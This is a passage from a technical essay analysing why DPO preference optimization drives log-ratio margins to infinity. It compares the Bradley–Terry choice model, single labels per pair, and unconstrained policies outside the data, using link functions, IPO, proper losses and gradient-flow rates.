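Labels can form a cycle even when Bradley–Terry is true. Suppose the true gaps from a to b and from b to c are both ln 4, so that a beats c with probability 16/17. If each of the three pairs is labelled once, the labels form a cycle about 7.5% of the time and a separable ordering the other 92.5%. When they form a cycle, the fit is finite but poor, because it scores all three responses equally.

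A finite fit becomes more likely as more responses are compared with one another. If all responses are equally good and each pair has one label, Ford's condition for a finite fit holds 25% of the time for three responses, 37.5% for four and 68% for six. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) reports simulations with ten items and four comparisons for each pair, in which the condition held 98.8% of the time. The paper notes that when the condition fails, gradient descent without regularization sends the estimates to infinity.

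### One pair for each prompt

In a typical preference dataset, each prompt comes with two responses and one label, and neither response appears in any other comparison. Such data are separable because scoring every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 puts the winner above the loser in every comparison, regardless of the labels or the true preferences. Multiplying all the scores by any number greater than 1 then lowers the loss on every pair. A tabular policy can represent any set of scores, so its empirical loss has no minimum at finite scores.

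Counting comparisons leads to the same conclusion. For Ford's condition to hold, every response must win at least once, so there must be at least as many comparisons as responses. Disjoint pairs supply only half that number. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Its 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating N scores from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to N log N, but preference data for training language models often contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses.

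Fisch and colleagues prove the result for DPO itself. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the training pairs are disjoint and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Because the pairs are disjoint, no response belongs to more than one pair, and the same pair cannot appear twice with opposite labels. Under these assumptions, every global minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite log-ratio margin on every training pair, for any positive β.

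In the proof, each response has one parameter. The sum that normalizes the policy cancels, so the gap Δ for a pair depends only on the parameters of its two responses. No other pair involves those parameters, so training can change each gap independently. Each pair contributes −log σ(Δ) to the loss, and this term approaches its lower limit of zero only as Δ goes to infinity. The proposition determines the ratio of the two probabilities but not how likely the preferred response becomes.

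Fisch and colleagues introduce the proposition as an illustration of the Bradley–Terry problem that Azar and colleagues describe. But p* appears in neither the assumptions nor the proof. The margin is infinite whether p* is 0.99, 0.8 or even 0.5, where people have no preference on average and either label is equally likely. The proof depends only on each pair having a single label, the policy being able to fit each pair separately, and the loss reaching its lower limit only as the margin goes to infinity.

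The gap Δ stays finite in any real training run. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the gap on an isolated pair eventually grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to Δ, and so 2.3/β to the log-ratio margin. A larger β slows the policy's drift but does not stop it.

### Labels per pair in public datasets

Most public datasets cannot provide a p̂ between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the vast majority either used a single rater or released only an aggregated preference. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also notes that most earlier work used only binary labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studies two exceptions, one with four annotations per pair and the other, HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* describes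 how two other widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), got their scores.

| Dataset | Where the preference comes from | What is available for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | One human rater | One label |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10 | One ordering, from the scores |
| SHP | Reddit users vote on each response | One ordering, from the vote totals |
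| HelpSteer2 | Several human annotators score each response | Three to five judgements, 12,000 pairs |

UltraFeedback and SHP are separable because each label only records which response has the higher score, given by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback and by the vote count in SHP. Labels derived from scores can never form a cycle, so comparing more of the responses to the same prompt would not make the gaps finite, though it could if people judged each pair independently.

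Even with three to five annotators per pair, many pairs get unanimous labels. At p* = 0.8, three annotators all agree 52% of the time and five all agree 33% of the time. Chen and colleagues calculated how well a perfectly trained model would rank responses, using the share of raters who preferred each response in the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with model responses. When all raters agreed, the share was 1 and the formula for the best policy gave infinite odds, so they replaced the 1 with a slightly lower value.

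Developers can also lose the benefit of repeated labels before training begins, because they usually keep only the majority's choice. With five annotators and p* = 0.8, the majority picks the less popular response about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single annotator. But a three-to-two vote then produces the same label as a five-to-nothing vote, and the DPO loss treats both as certain. Majority voting therefore makes the label more reliable but doesn't make the gap finite. The loss has to use the vote shares or some other soft label to do that.

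### How pairs can inform one another

The argument so far assumes a tabular policy. But in a language model, the same parameters affect many responses, so a label on one pair can change the gap on another. This sharing of parameters is one form of the "further structure" that can replace repeated annotation.

Suppose five different pairs look identical to a model because the two responses differ in the same features each time. Each pair has one label, and four of the five labels point the same way. A logistic regression on those features has to give all five pairs the same gap, and the best value is ln 4. A tabular policy would instead give all five infinite gaps, one of them in the opposite direction. The labels are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's freedom to treat the pairs separately.

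Statisticians routinely estimate probabilities without repeated observations of each case. A medical study may record one outcome for each patient and still estimate how risk depends on age, because it can combine data from patients of similar age. Sun and colleagues make the same argument for reward models. They point out that estimating a separate reward for every response is impractical with so few comparisons, and that sports analysts predict a new team's strength from its features. For text, the features can be an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the response.

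Sun and colleagues also prove that a neural network trained on such features, with one label for each comparison, can recover the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding and that training comes close enough to the best fit. Their measure of error caps the penalty for any one prediction, because a prediction of exactly 0 or 1 could otherwise make the error infinite. Wills and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for DPO's loss that separate the error due to limited data from the error due to Bradley–Terry being false. Those bounds cover scores clipped to a fixed range, so the gaps between scores cannot be infinite.

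It is less clear whether large language models are constrained enough to benefit. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) approximates the model by its first-order response to small changes in the parameters. DPO then becomes a logistic regression in which each pair has as many features as the model has parameters. If no pair's features are a weighted sum of other pairs' features, the regression can assign any gap to each pair, and the data are separable again. This requires at least as many parameters as pairs, which a model with billions of parameters easily has. The paper assumes that its data are separable without testing this. Near-duplicate pairs with opposite labels could make the data inseparable, or separable only with very large parameter changes.

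When the data are separable, the parameters of such a regression grow without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that under gradient descent their direction still converges to the one that makes the smallest gap in the dataset as large as possible for parameters of a given size. The model may therefore rank new pairs sensibly even though its gaps on the training data grow to infinity.

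Reward models offer some evidence on how far shared parameters help. They are usually large neural networks, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* cites a 2022 report by Ouyang and colleagues that their loss on held-out comparisons can start to rise after one pass through the data. During the first pass, every comparison is new to the model, so its training loss can fall only if what it learned from earlier comparisons carries over. From the second pass on, the model can also lower its training loss by fitting the particular labels it has already seen.

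## The case that the loss leaves the policy unconstrained outside the data

The third diagnosis concerns responses that nobody has compared, whereas the first two concern the reward gap between a pair of compared responses. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives to the two responses in each pair, so the loss does not directly constrain the probability of any other response. A loss with another choice model and a thousand labels on each pair would still depend only on these ratios, so on this view neither the Bradley–Terry model nor the shortage of labels is the main fault.

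Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, attribute the failure of DPO's regularization to this lack of constraint, since the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall by the same factor without changing the loss.

### More unknowns than comparisons

In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as an under-constrained regression. The unknowns are the log-ratios u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), one for each possible response, and the loss for each comparison depends only on the difference u(y_w) − u(y_l). If a prompt has K possible responses, the policy has K − 1 free values, because the probabilities must sum to one. One comparison constrains one of them, leaving K − 2 free. The loss is convex in the log-ratios but flat in every direction that preserves the recorded differences.

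Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the loss has one minimum, it has infinitely many. They start from an optimal policy, lower the log-probabilities of the recorded responses without changing the differences between them, and give the freed probability to an unrecorded response. They consider it hard to find a suitable way to lower the log-probabilities, but subtracting the same amount from the log-probability of every recorded response to a prompt always works.

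Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and one preferring y₂ to y₁. With a uniform reference policy, the loss is lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, so it doesn't determine how much probability y₃ gets. A policy that gives y₁ and y₂ 50% each reaches the minimum, but so does one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on y₃, which no annotator has seen. The fitted gap is zero and the labels are not unanimous, so neither of the first two diagnoses explains why the loss leaves y₃'s probability open.

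### What Corollary 1 allows

Fisch and colleagues combine this freedom with the infinite gap in their Corollary 1. It keeps the assumptions of their Proposition 1, that the pairs are disjoint and every response has its own parameter, and adds that the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy then minimizes the DPO loss, in the limit, exactly when it gives the rejected responses a total probability of zero and every preferred response a probability above zero. This is because an infinite margin requires an infinite ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l). Since no probability exceeds 1, π(y_l) must be zero, while π(y_w) only has to be positive.

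These conditions do not require the preferred responses to be likely. Suppose β = 1 and the two responses in a pair are equally likely under the reference policy. A policy that produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time and the rejected one otherwise has a loss of about 10⁻⁶. Another policy produces the preferred response once in a million times, the rejected one once in 10²⁰ times, and something else the rest of the time. Its loss is about 10⁻¹⁴, so it is the better policy by DPO's measure.

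The corollary identifies the optimal policies but does not show that training finds the bad ones. Plain gradient descent from the reference policy does not reach them when every response has its own parameter and each prompt has one pair. Each step raises the preferred response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves all others unchanged. If the two responses start at 10% each, then when the margin reaches ln 100, the preferred response has a probability of 55%, the rejected one 0.6% and all others together 44%. The preferred response approaches 100% with further training. With one pair per prompt and plain gradient descent, it can lose probability only if responses share parameters, as they do in a language model.

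### A language with two words

Fisch and colleagues study the effect of sharing parameters in a bag-of-words model, which draws each word of a fixed-length response independently. The model has one parameter per vocabulary word, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of the sum of its words' parameters.

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, a and b, every response has three words, and the reference policy gives each of the eight possible responses a probability of 12.5%. An annotator prefers "a a b" to "a a a". The two responses differ only in the last word, so training raises the parameter for b and lowers the one for a by the same amount. The preferred response contains two a's and one b, so it becomes less likely from the first step.

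| Margin h | DPO loss at β = 1 | "a a b" (preferred) | "a a a" (rejected) | "b b b" (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03% | below 0.001% | 95% |

Fisch and colleagues prove that probability moves towards responses made up entirely of the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, in this case b.

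The preferred response's probability can rise for a while before it falls, because the proof shows only that an upper bound on it falls. In an example with the words a, b and c, where "a b" is preferred to "a c", the probability of "a b" rises from 11% to about 16% as the margin reaches 1.7. At a margin of 6, it is down to 4.5%, and the probability of "b b" is 90%. Stopping training at the peak would work for this pair, but Fisch and colleagues point out that the preferred response degrades faster when the two responses are similar. A single stopping time would therefore be too late for some pairs and too early for others.

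In the table, the probabilities of the responses depend only on h, whatever loss, choice model or number of labels produced it. Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, annotators prefer "a a b" 80% of the time, and the number of labels is unlimited. DPO at β = 1 then stops at a margin of ln 4, where the preferred response has a probability of 3.2% and "b b b" has 51%. At β = 5, it stops at a margin of 0.28, and the preferred response has 10.6%. When the gap is finite, a larger β reduces how much probability the preferred response loses, but it still loses some.

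Rafailov and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small neural network that chose one of three actions at each step of a decision tree. They trained it to imitate one path through the tree, then on a single comparison that favoured that path over another. Under each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, both paths became less likely, and some paths outside the data became substantially more likely.

### Why IPO's finite target does not help here

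Azar and colleagues write that IPO, unlike DPO, "always regularizes its solution" towards the reference policy by controlling the log-ratio margin. An example in their appendix shows that this control applies only to recorded pairs. In the example, the reference policy is uniform over three actions, but the policy μ that generates the data chooses y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/2 each and never chooses y₃. The IPO loss then depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), and every policy with the right ratio minimizes it.

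If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂ and τ = 0.5, the right ratio is e, about 2.7. All of the following policies minimize the IPO loss:

| y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 17% | 36% | 0.07 |
| 73% | 27% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 0.73% | 0.27% | 99% | 1.04 |

The largest possible KL divergence from the reference here is ln 3, about 1.10. The last policy has moved nearly that far without raising the loss.

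Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single optimum excludes this case by assuming that μ and the reference policy can produce the same responses. The assumption holds if developers sample the data from the reference policy. But the proof concerns the population loss, which averages over every pair that μ could produce, and a real dataset contains very few of them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a 2026 paper, gives a more detailed condition. IPO's optimum is unique if the sampling policy can produce every response and the comparisons link all the responses into one connected graph. With one pair for each prompt, the recorded comparisons link only two responses. More labels on that pair would improve p̂ but would not link those two responses to any others, so the problem is too few compared responses rather than too few labels.

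Jiang and colleagues conclude that IPO's regularization also fails, because the data almost never provide enough constraints. This conclusion is true of the set of optimal policies, but it is too strong as a prediction about training, which starts at the reference policy and may stay near it.

### Two ways to measure distance from the reference policy

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, work out what these losses penalize near the starting point. DPO and IPO each apply a convex function f to βh, and when the margin is small,

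f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βh + ½ f″(0) · β²h².

The linear term falls as the margin grows because f′(0) is negative. The squared term penalises leaving the reference policy. For DPO, the approximation is ln 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8, which has a minimum at βh = 2. The exact loss for a pair with one label has no minimum, so the approximation overstates the penalty when the margin is large.

Even while the penalty is effective, it averages h² over the recorded pairs. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over responses that the current policy writes, and Tang and colleagues show that its gradient is also that of a squared penalty:

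∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ ∇ ½u(y)² ], with y drawn from the current policy π.

The two penalties differ because of where the responses come from, not because one uses pairs and the other uses single responses. If both responses in each pair came from the current policy, the average gradient of ½h² would be exactly twice the KL gradient, since the average of ∇u(y) under π is zero. In the last row of the IPO table, 99% of the samples from the current policy would be y₃, which never appears in the recorded pairs, and a KL penalty would push its probability back down.

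A separate reward model is also unconstrained outside the data, because it too is trained on recorded comparisons. In RLHF, though, the later reinforcement learning step measures the KL divergence on responses sampled from the policy. DPO has no such step, so the policy is unconstrained wherever the implied reward is.

Tang and colleagues give an example in which lowering the squared penalty fails to bring the policy back to the reference policy. The reference policy and the data distribution are both mixtures of three bell curves, and training can only shift the policy left or right. The squared penalty, computed on the data, and the KL divergence are both zero when the policy hasn't shifted, but the squared penalty has other local minima far from there, where gradient descent could get stuck. Close to the reference policy, the two measures rise and fall together, and they found the same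 in a language model trained to summarize. This limits the third diagnosis, because a policy that stays close to its starting point may have a low KL divergence even though the loss doesn't require it.

### Falling probabilities in language models

Razin and colleagues trained three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on single prompts with one-token answers, and found likelihood displacement in all three. The probability of the preferred token fell in every run, by between 21 and 96 percentage points, and IPO gave similar results. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%. This was benign because variants such as "yes" became more likely instead.

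Their explanation resembles the two-word example. A language model represents each token as a vector, and training on a pair favours tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, much of their shared meaning cancels. The tokens that gain most can then be unrelated or opposite in meaning to the preferred one, as "Yes" was. The analysis applies to any differentiable convex loss that initially favours a larger margin, so it does not depend on Bradley–Terry.

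For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two texts. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in this score. The probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with more similar responses, and it rose in the groups with the least similar ones. The same account fits their refusal experiment, in which both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the training pairs and Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

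The average log-probability of preferred responses can be expected to fall somewhat even when training goes well. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble samples from the reference policy. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive, so it should fall as the policy moves away from the reference.

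### What missing responses cannot explain

That the loss leaves the policy unconstrained outside the data explains where probability can go, but not why the gap on a recorded pair is infinite. In Azar and colleagues' example with three ordered actions, the dataset compares every pair, so no action is outside the data. DPO still becomes deterministic.

Corollary 1 also takes its infinite margin from Proposition 1, which derives it from pairs with a single label. In the two-word example, the shared parameters move probability to "b b b", but the labels and the loss determine how much moves. If the only label favours "a a b", DPO has no finite stopping point, and the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses go to zero.

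## Does the gap stay infinite under another choice model?

*Iterative Data Smoothing* kept the Bradley–Terry model and varied the number of labels. The reverse test is to keep one label on every pair and replace the logistic function with another link function. If the infinite gap then disappears, the choice model must contribute to the gap, because each pair still has only one label.

This test needs only algebra. With disjoint pairs and a tabular policy, no pair affects another, so it is enough to analyse one pair whose only label favours y.

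### Link functions as models of noise

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, write the general choice model as

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = F( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

where the link function F never decreases and F(−z) = 1 − F(z). Bradley–Terry is the case F = σ.

Other links come from assumptions about noise. Suppose an annotator perceives the reward gap plus a random error, and picks y when the sum is positive. If the error is symmetric around zero, F is its cumulative distribution function, and 1 − F(Δ) is the probability that the error reverses a gap of Δ. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proves that the Bradley–Terry model results when each reward has its own error from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. Normally distributed errors give the probit model, which *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*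 (2024) traces to Thurstone in 1927. The same paper says both models are often the most accurate when the options are close in value. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) adds Laplace and Student-t noise, which produce extreme errors more often than normal noise.

All of these links are nearly straight lines around a gap of zero. They differ in how they approach 1, which is where a unanimous label pushes the fitted probability.

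### The condition for a finite optimum

With one label in favour of y, maximum likelihood minimizes −log F(Δ). Suppose F never decreases and approaches 1 as the gap Δ grows. Then the loss has a minimum at a finite gap if and only if F reaches 1 at a finite gap.

If F equals 1 at some finite gap, the loss there is zero, which is the lowest it can be. If F stays below 1 at every finite gap, then for any gap Δ₁ there is a larger gap Δ₂ with F(Δ₂) > F(Δ₁), because F approaches 1. The loss is lower at Δ₂, so no finite gap minimizes it.

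The argument depends on whether the noise has an upper limit, not on the true preference p* or the exact shape of F. Logistic, normal, Laplace and Student-t errors can all be arbitrarily large, so no finite gap makes the observed choice certain, and widening the gap always improves the fit. Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with the probit model therefore leaves the gap infinite.

The gap also stays infinite if we allow for careless annotators. If they answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow Bradley–Terry, then F(Δ) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ). This link approaches 0.95 but never reaches it, so the loss still has no minimum at any finite Δ. With a link that levels off below 1, the loss has such a minimum exactly when F reaches its highest value at some finite Δ.

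The closest published result is for linear models on separable data. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) observe that a loss that always decreases towards its lower limit, such as the logistic, exponential or probit loss, has no finite minimum on such data. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves the general statement, which extends the result from isolated pairs to linear models whose pairs share parameters.

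### Noise with an upper limit

Now suppose that the error is uniform between −1 and 1. The link is then

F(Δ) = (1 + Δ)/2 for gaps between −1 and 1,

with F = 0 below that range and F = 1 above it. Under this model, annotators never pick the worse response once the rewards differ by 1 or more.

The loss −log F(Δ) is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.29 at 0.5, and zero at 1 and every larger gap. Any gap of at least 1 is therefore optimal, whether finite or infinite. Training that starts from the reference policy and takes small steps stops at 1, where the slope becomes zero. A larger β then keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the trained policy produces the preferred one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 55% of the time at β = 5.

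Not every likelihood objective diverges on a single label, so the broadest form of the label diagnosis is false. The objective does diverge if its link function never reaches 1, and neither of the two links in common use does.

With repeated labels, each of these links fits the gap at which F equals the share of labels for y:

| Share of labels for y | Logistic link | Probit link | Uniform-noise link |
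|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 0.98 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | any gap of 1 or more |

The last row covers both a pair labelled once and Azar and colleagues' case of a preference everyone shares. The uniform-noise link allows a finite gap in both cases.

A uniform-noise choice model does not improve the estimate of the preference. If p* = 0.8, the correct gap under this model is 0.6. Training on a single label drives the gap to 1 with probability 0.8 and to −1 with probability 0.2, and in both cases the fitted model predicts the observed choice with probability 1. This is still overfitting in the statistical sense, and the link only limits how far the error in p̂ can move the policy.

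Uniform noise can also leave gradient descent with no usable direction, because F is flat where the gap exceeds 1. If the model already has such a gap in favour of y and a new label favours y′, the observed choice has probability zero and the loss is infinite. Conflicting labels and shared parameters could both cause this.

### Changing the loss instead

Maximum likelihood is only one way to score a prediction. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) separates the choice of link, which connects scores with probabilities, from the choice of loss, which measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) does the same. A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes its average value. The logarithmic loss of maximum likelihood and squared error are both proper.

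Tang and colleagues do not assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry. They list six losses from the classification literature, each of which can train a policy when Δ = βh replaces the classifier's score. The slopes and minima below follow from their formulas.

| Loss | Formula | Smallest with one label | Slope at a gap of 5 | Smallest if 80% of labels favour y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | only at infinity | −0.0067 | 1.39 |
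| Exponential | e^(−Δ) | only at infinity | −0.0067 | 0.69 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^Δ)² | only at infinity | −0.00009 | 1.39 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − Δ) | any gap of 1 or more | 0 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − Δ)² | any gap of 1 or more | 0 | 0.6 |
| Squared (IPO) | (Δ − 1)² | exactly 1 | +8 | 0.6 |

The squared loss is IPO with β = 2τ, apart from a constant factor. Training keeps widening the gap where the slope is negative and narrows it again where the slope is positive. Of the six losses, only the squared loss has a positive slope when the single label agrees with the model.

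SLiC stops widening the gap at 1, and IPO pulls a margin above its fixed target back toward that target. Some descriptions of these methods miss this. According to Xiao and colleagues, minimizing the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss essentially amounts to maximizing the difference in reward. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, describes IPO as encouraging the margin to exceed the target.

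A loss with a finite optimum can also lose information about how strong a preference is. The hinge loss has its minimum at a gap of 1 whether 60% or 99% of the labels favour y. The squared loss keeps this information, since its minimum is at a gap of 0.2 for 60% and 0.98 for 99%.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of loss with Azar and colleagues' ordering of three actions. For any fixed β, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep raising the probability of the best action, while the other three keep the policy from becoming deterministic. At β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, gradient descent with small steps on the hinge loss gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The squared loss gives 56%, 29% and 15%. These are closer to uniform because the squared loss also pulls the gap between the best and worst actions toward its target of 1, while the hinge loss lets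 that gap grow to 2.

The choice among the smooth losses matters less early in training. Under Tang and colleagues' small-margin approximation, a loss f with strength β behaves like IPO with strength |f″(0)/f′(0)| · β. For the logistic loss this factor is ½, so DPO with strength β starts out like IPO with strength β/2.

### Squared error with two different links

Comparing the Savage loss with IPO isolates the effect of the link, because both are squared errors. If the label counts as 1 and the prediction is F(Δ), the squared error is (1 − F(Δ))². The logistic link turns this into

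(1 − σ(Δ))² = 1/(1 + e^Δ)²,

which is the Savage loss. The linear link F(Δ) = (1 + Δ)/2, without the limits at 0 and 1, gives

(1 − (1 + Δ)/2)² = (Δ − 1)²/4,

which is IPO's loss apart from the factor of 4. The two losses measure error in the same way, but the Savage loss pushes the gap to infinity and IPO's loss stops at 1.

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos developed the Savage loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* to be robust to outliers. The loss never exceeds 1, however wrong the prediction is, so a wrong label has little influence when many other comparisons contradict it. If the wrong label is on an isolated pair, no other comparison contradicts it, and minimizing the loss drives the gap to infinity in the wrong direction.

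The logarithmic loss and squared error can each be combined with either link:

| Measure of error | Logistic link | Linear link with limits at 0 and 1 | Linear link without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log F | infinite gap (DPO) | any gap of 1 or more | infinite gap |
| (1 − F)² | infinite gap (Savage) | any gap of 1 or more | exactly 1 (IPO) |

When F is a probability, switching between the two measures of error doesn't change whether the optimum is finite. Agarwal states that under a strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probability minimizes, the penalty for an observed outcome always falls as its predicted probability rises. The best gap is therefore wherever F is highest, so the earlier proof works for any such loss.

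The right-hand column differs because the unbounded linear link can exceed 1. At a gap of 3, it predicts that 200% of annotators prefer y. Squared error rises once the prediction passes 1, which pulls the gap back, whereas −log F keeps falling. IPO's unique finite margin therefore depends on both the linear link and the squared error. The link in this version of IPO is also not a choice model, because its values are not always probabilities.

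Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *DPO Unchained* that the choice model and the final loss can be chosen independently. For any strictly increasing link and any loss that always falls as the gap grows, they construct a strictly proper loss that connects the two. DPO's loss can therefore be paired with a probit model as well as with Bradley–Terry. But this doesn't change what DPO learns from many labels. If annotators follow the probit model with a gap of 0.84, about 80% of them prefer y, and DPO still fits a gap of ln 4.

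This theorem weakens the case against Bradley–Terry in particular. Every loss it covers keeps falling as the gap grows, so a single label drives the gap to infinity whichever choice model goes with the loss. The theorem excludes losses that eventually rise again, and Zhou and colleagues give IPO's as an example. They warn that such losses can cause problems in optimization, but the rise also keeps IPO's margin finite.

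### How fast the gap grows

An infinite optimum does little harm if training approaches it slowly enough. To compare links, consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let the gap itself be the parameter, start it at zero, and let t be the sum of all step sizes so far. Under the logistic loss, the gap grows at the rate

dΔ/dt = σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

and integrating gives e^Δ + Δ = t + 1. The exponential soon dominates the left side, so Δ grows like log t.

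For the probit link, the rate is φ(Δ)/Φ(Δ), where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ is its slope. At large gaps, this is close to e^(−Δ²/2)/√(2π), which shrinks much faster than the logistic rate. The time to reach a gap of Δ therefore grows roughly like e^(Δ²/2), so Δ grows like √(2 log t).

The rates that Nacson and colleagues derive for linear models imply the same two patterns. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) similarly shows that the scores must grow in proportion to √log(1/ε) to bring the probit loss down to ε. For a loss of one in a million, the gap is 4.75 with the probit link and 13.8 with the logistic link.

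| Link and loss | Gap at t = 100 | Gap at t = 10,000 | Gap at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t link (2 degrees of freedom), −log F | 4.2 | 14.1 | 44.7 |
| Logistic link, −log F (DPO) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Logistic link, squared error (Savage) | 2.8 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Probit link, −log F | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Uniform-noise link, −log F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The units of reward differ between links, which accounts for part of the contrast. Rescaling the probit link to match the logistic link's slope at zero raises its gap at t = 1,000,000 from 5.4 to 8.3, still well below the logistic link's 13.8.

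With β = 5 and two responses that start out equally likely, the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 94% at a gap of 13.8, 75% at a gap of 5.4, and 55% at a gap of 1. A developer who stops training at a fixed time could therefore see less drift with a probit link, even though the probit link's optimum is just as extreme as DPO's.

The Student-t row shows that replacing Bradley–Terry can also make the problem worse. When large errors are common, fitting a unanimous label requires a much wider gap, which grows as a power of t rather than as log t. With two degrees of freedom, the gap grows in proportion to the fourth root of t.

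The strength β also affects training speed. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* points out that the gradient with respect to the log-ratio margin contains a factor of β for every link in the class it studies, not only the logistic one. Dividing the loss by β removes this factor without changing the optimum. The optimizer also affects training speed, since Adam offsets part of the slowdown that gradient flow predicts.

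In linear models, slower growth can come with slower convergence of the parameters' direction, which determines how the model ranks new pairs. Nacson and colleagues prove that this direction converges fastest for losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss. For the probit loss, their bound on the error shrinks only like 1/√log t, compared with 1/log t for the logistic loss. They suggest this may be one reason practitioners prefer the logistic loss.

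### Three assumptions behind one name

Writers who blame "Bradley–Terry" for the infinite gap may mean the assumption that each response has a single reward, that the link function is logistic, or that training maximizes the likelihood of the labels.

Giving each response a single reward does not cause the infinite gap, since IPO does the same and its gap is finite. Tang and colleagues attribute the reward difference in these losses to the RLHF objective, which maximizes one number per response, rather than to Bradley–Terry. DPO and IPO both pass Gaikwad's test for the single-reward assumption, which checks that the gaps around any cycle of three responses add up to zero. Dropping the assumption would make infinite gaps more common. On the three-way cycle, single rewards keep the fit finite, but a model that fitted each pair's gap independently would make all three gaps infinite.

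The logistic link contributes to the divergence only because it never reaches 1, a property many other links share. Its exact shape affects only how fast the gap diverges.

The gap also grows without limit under the Savage loss, which doesn't use maximum likelihood, whereas maximum likelihood with uniform noise gives a finite gap. A developer who believes that annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly can still train with the hinge loss, which stops widening the gap once the model predicts a preference of 73%, but the fitted gap then no longer estimates the true one.

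Azar and colleagues can therefore still claim that an unbounded logit turns a preference of 1 into an infinite reward gap, and that a bounded function prevents this without new labels. Their argument isn't specific to Bradley–Terry, and it gives no reason to stop assigning each response a reward.

Those who blame single labels can still argue that, whenever p* is below 1, the infinite gap comes from the sample and not from people's preferences. Changing the link does not bring p̂ closer to p*. With the uniform-noise link, the assumed width of the noise determines the size of the fitted gap on an isolated pair.

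## What remains wrong with unlimited labels

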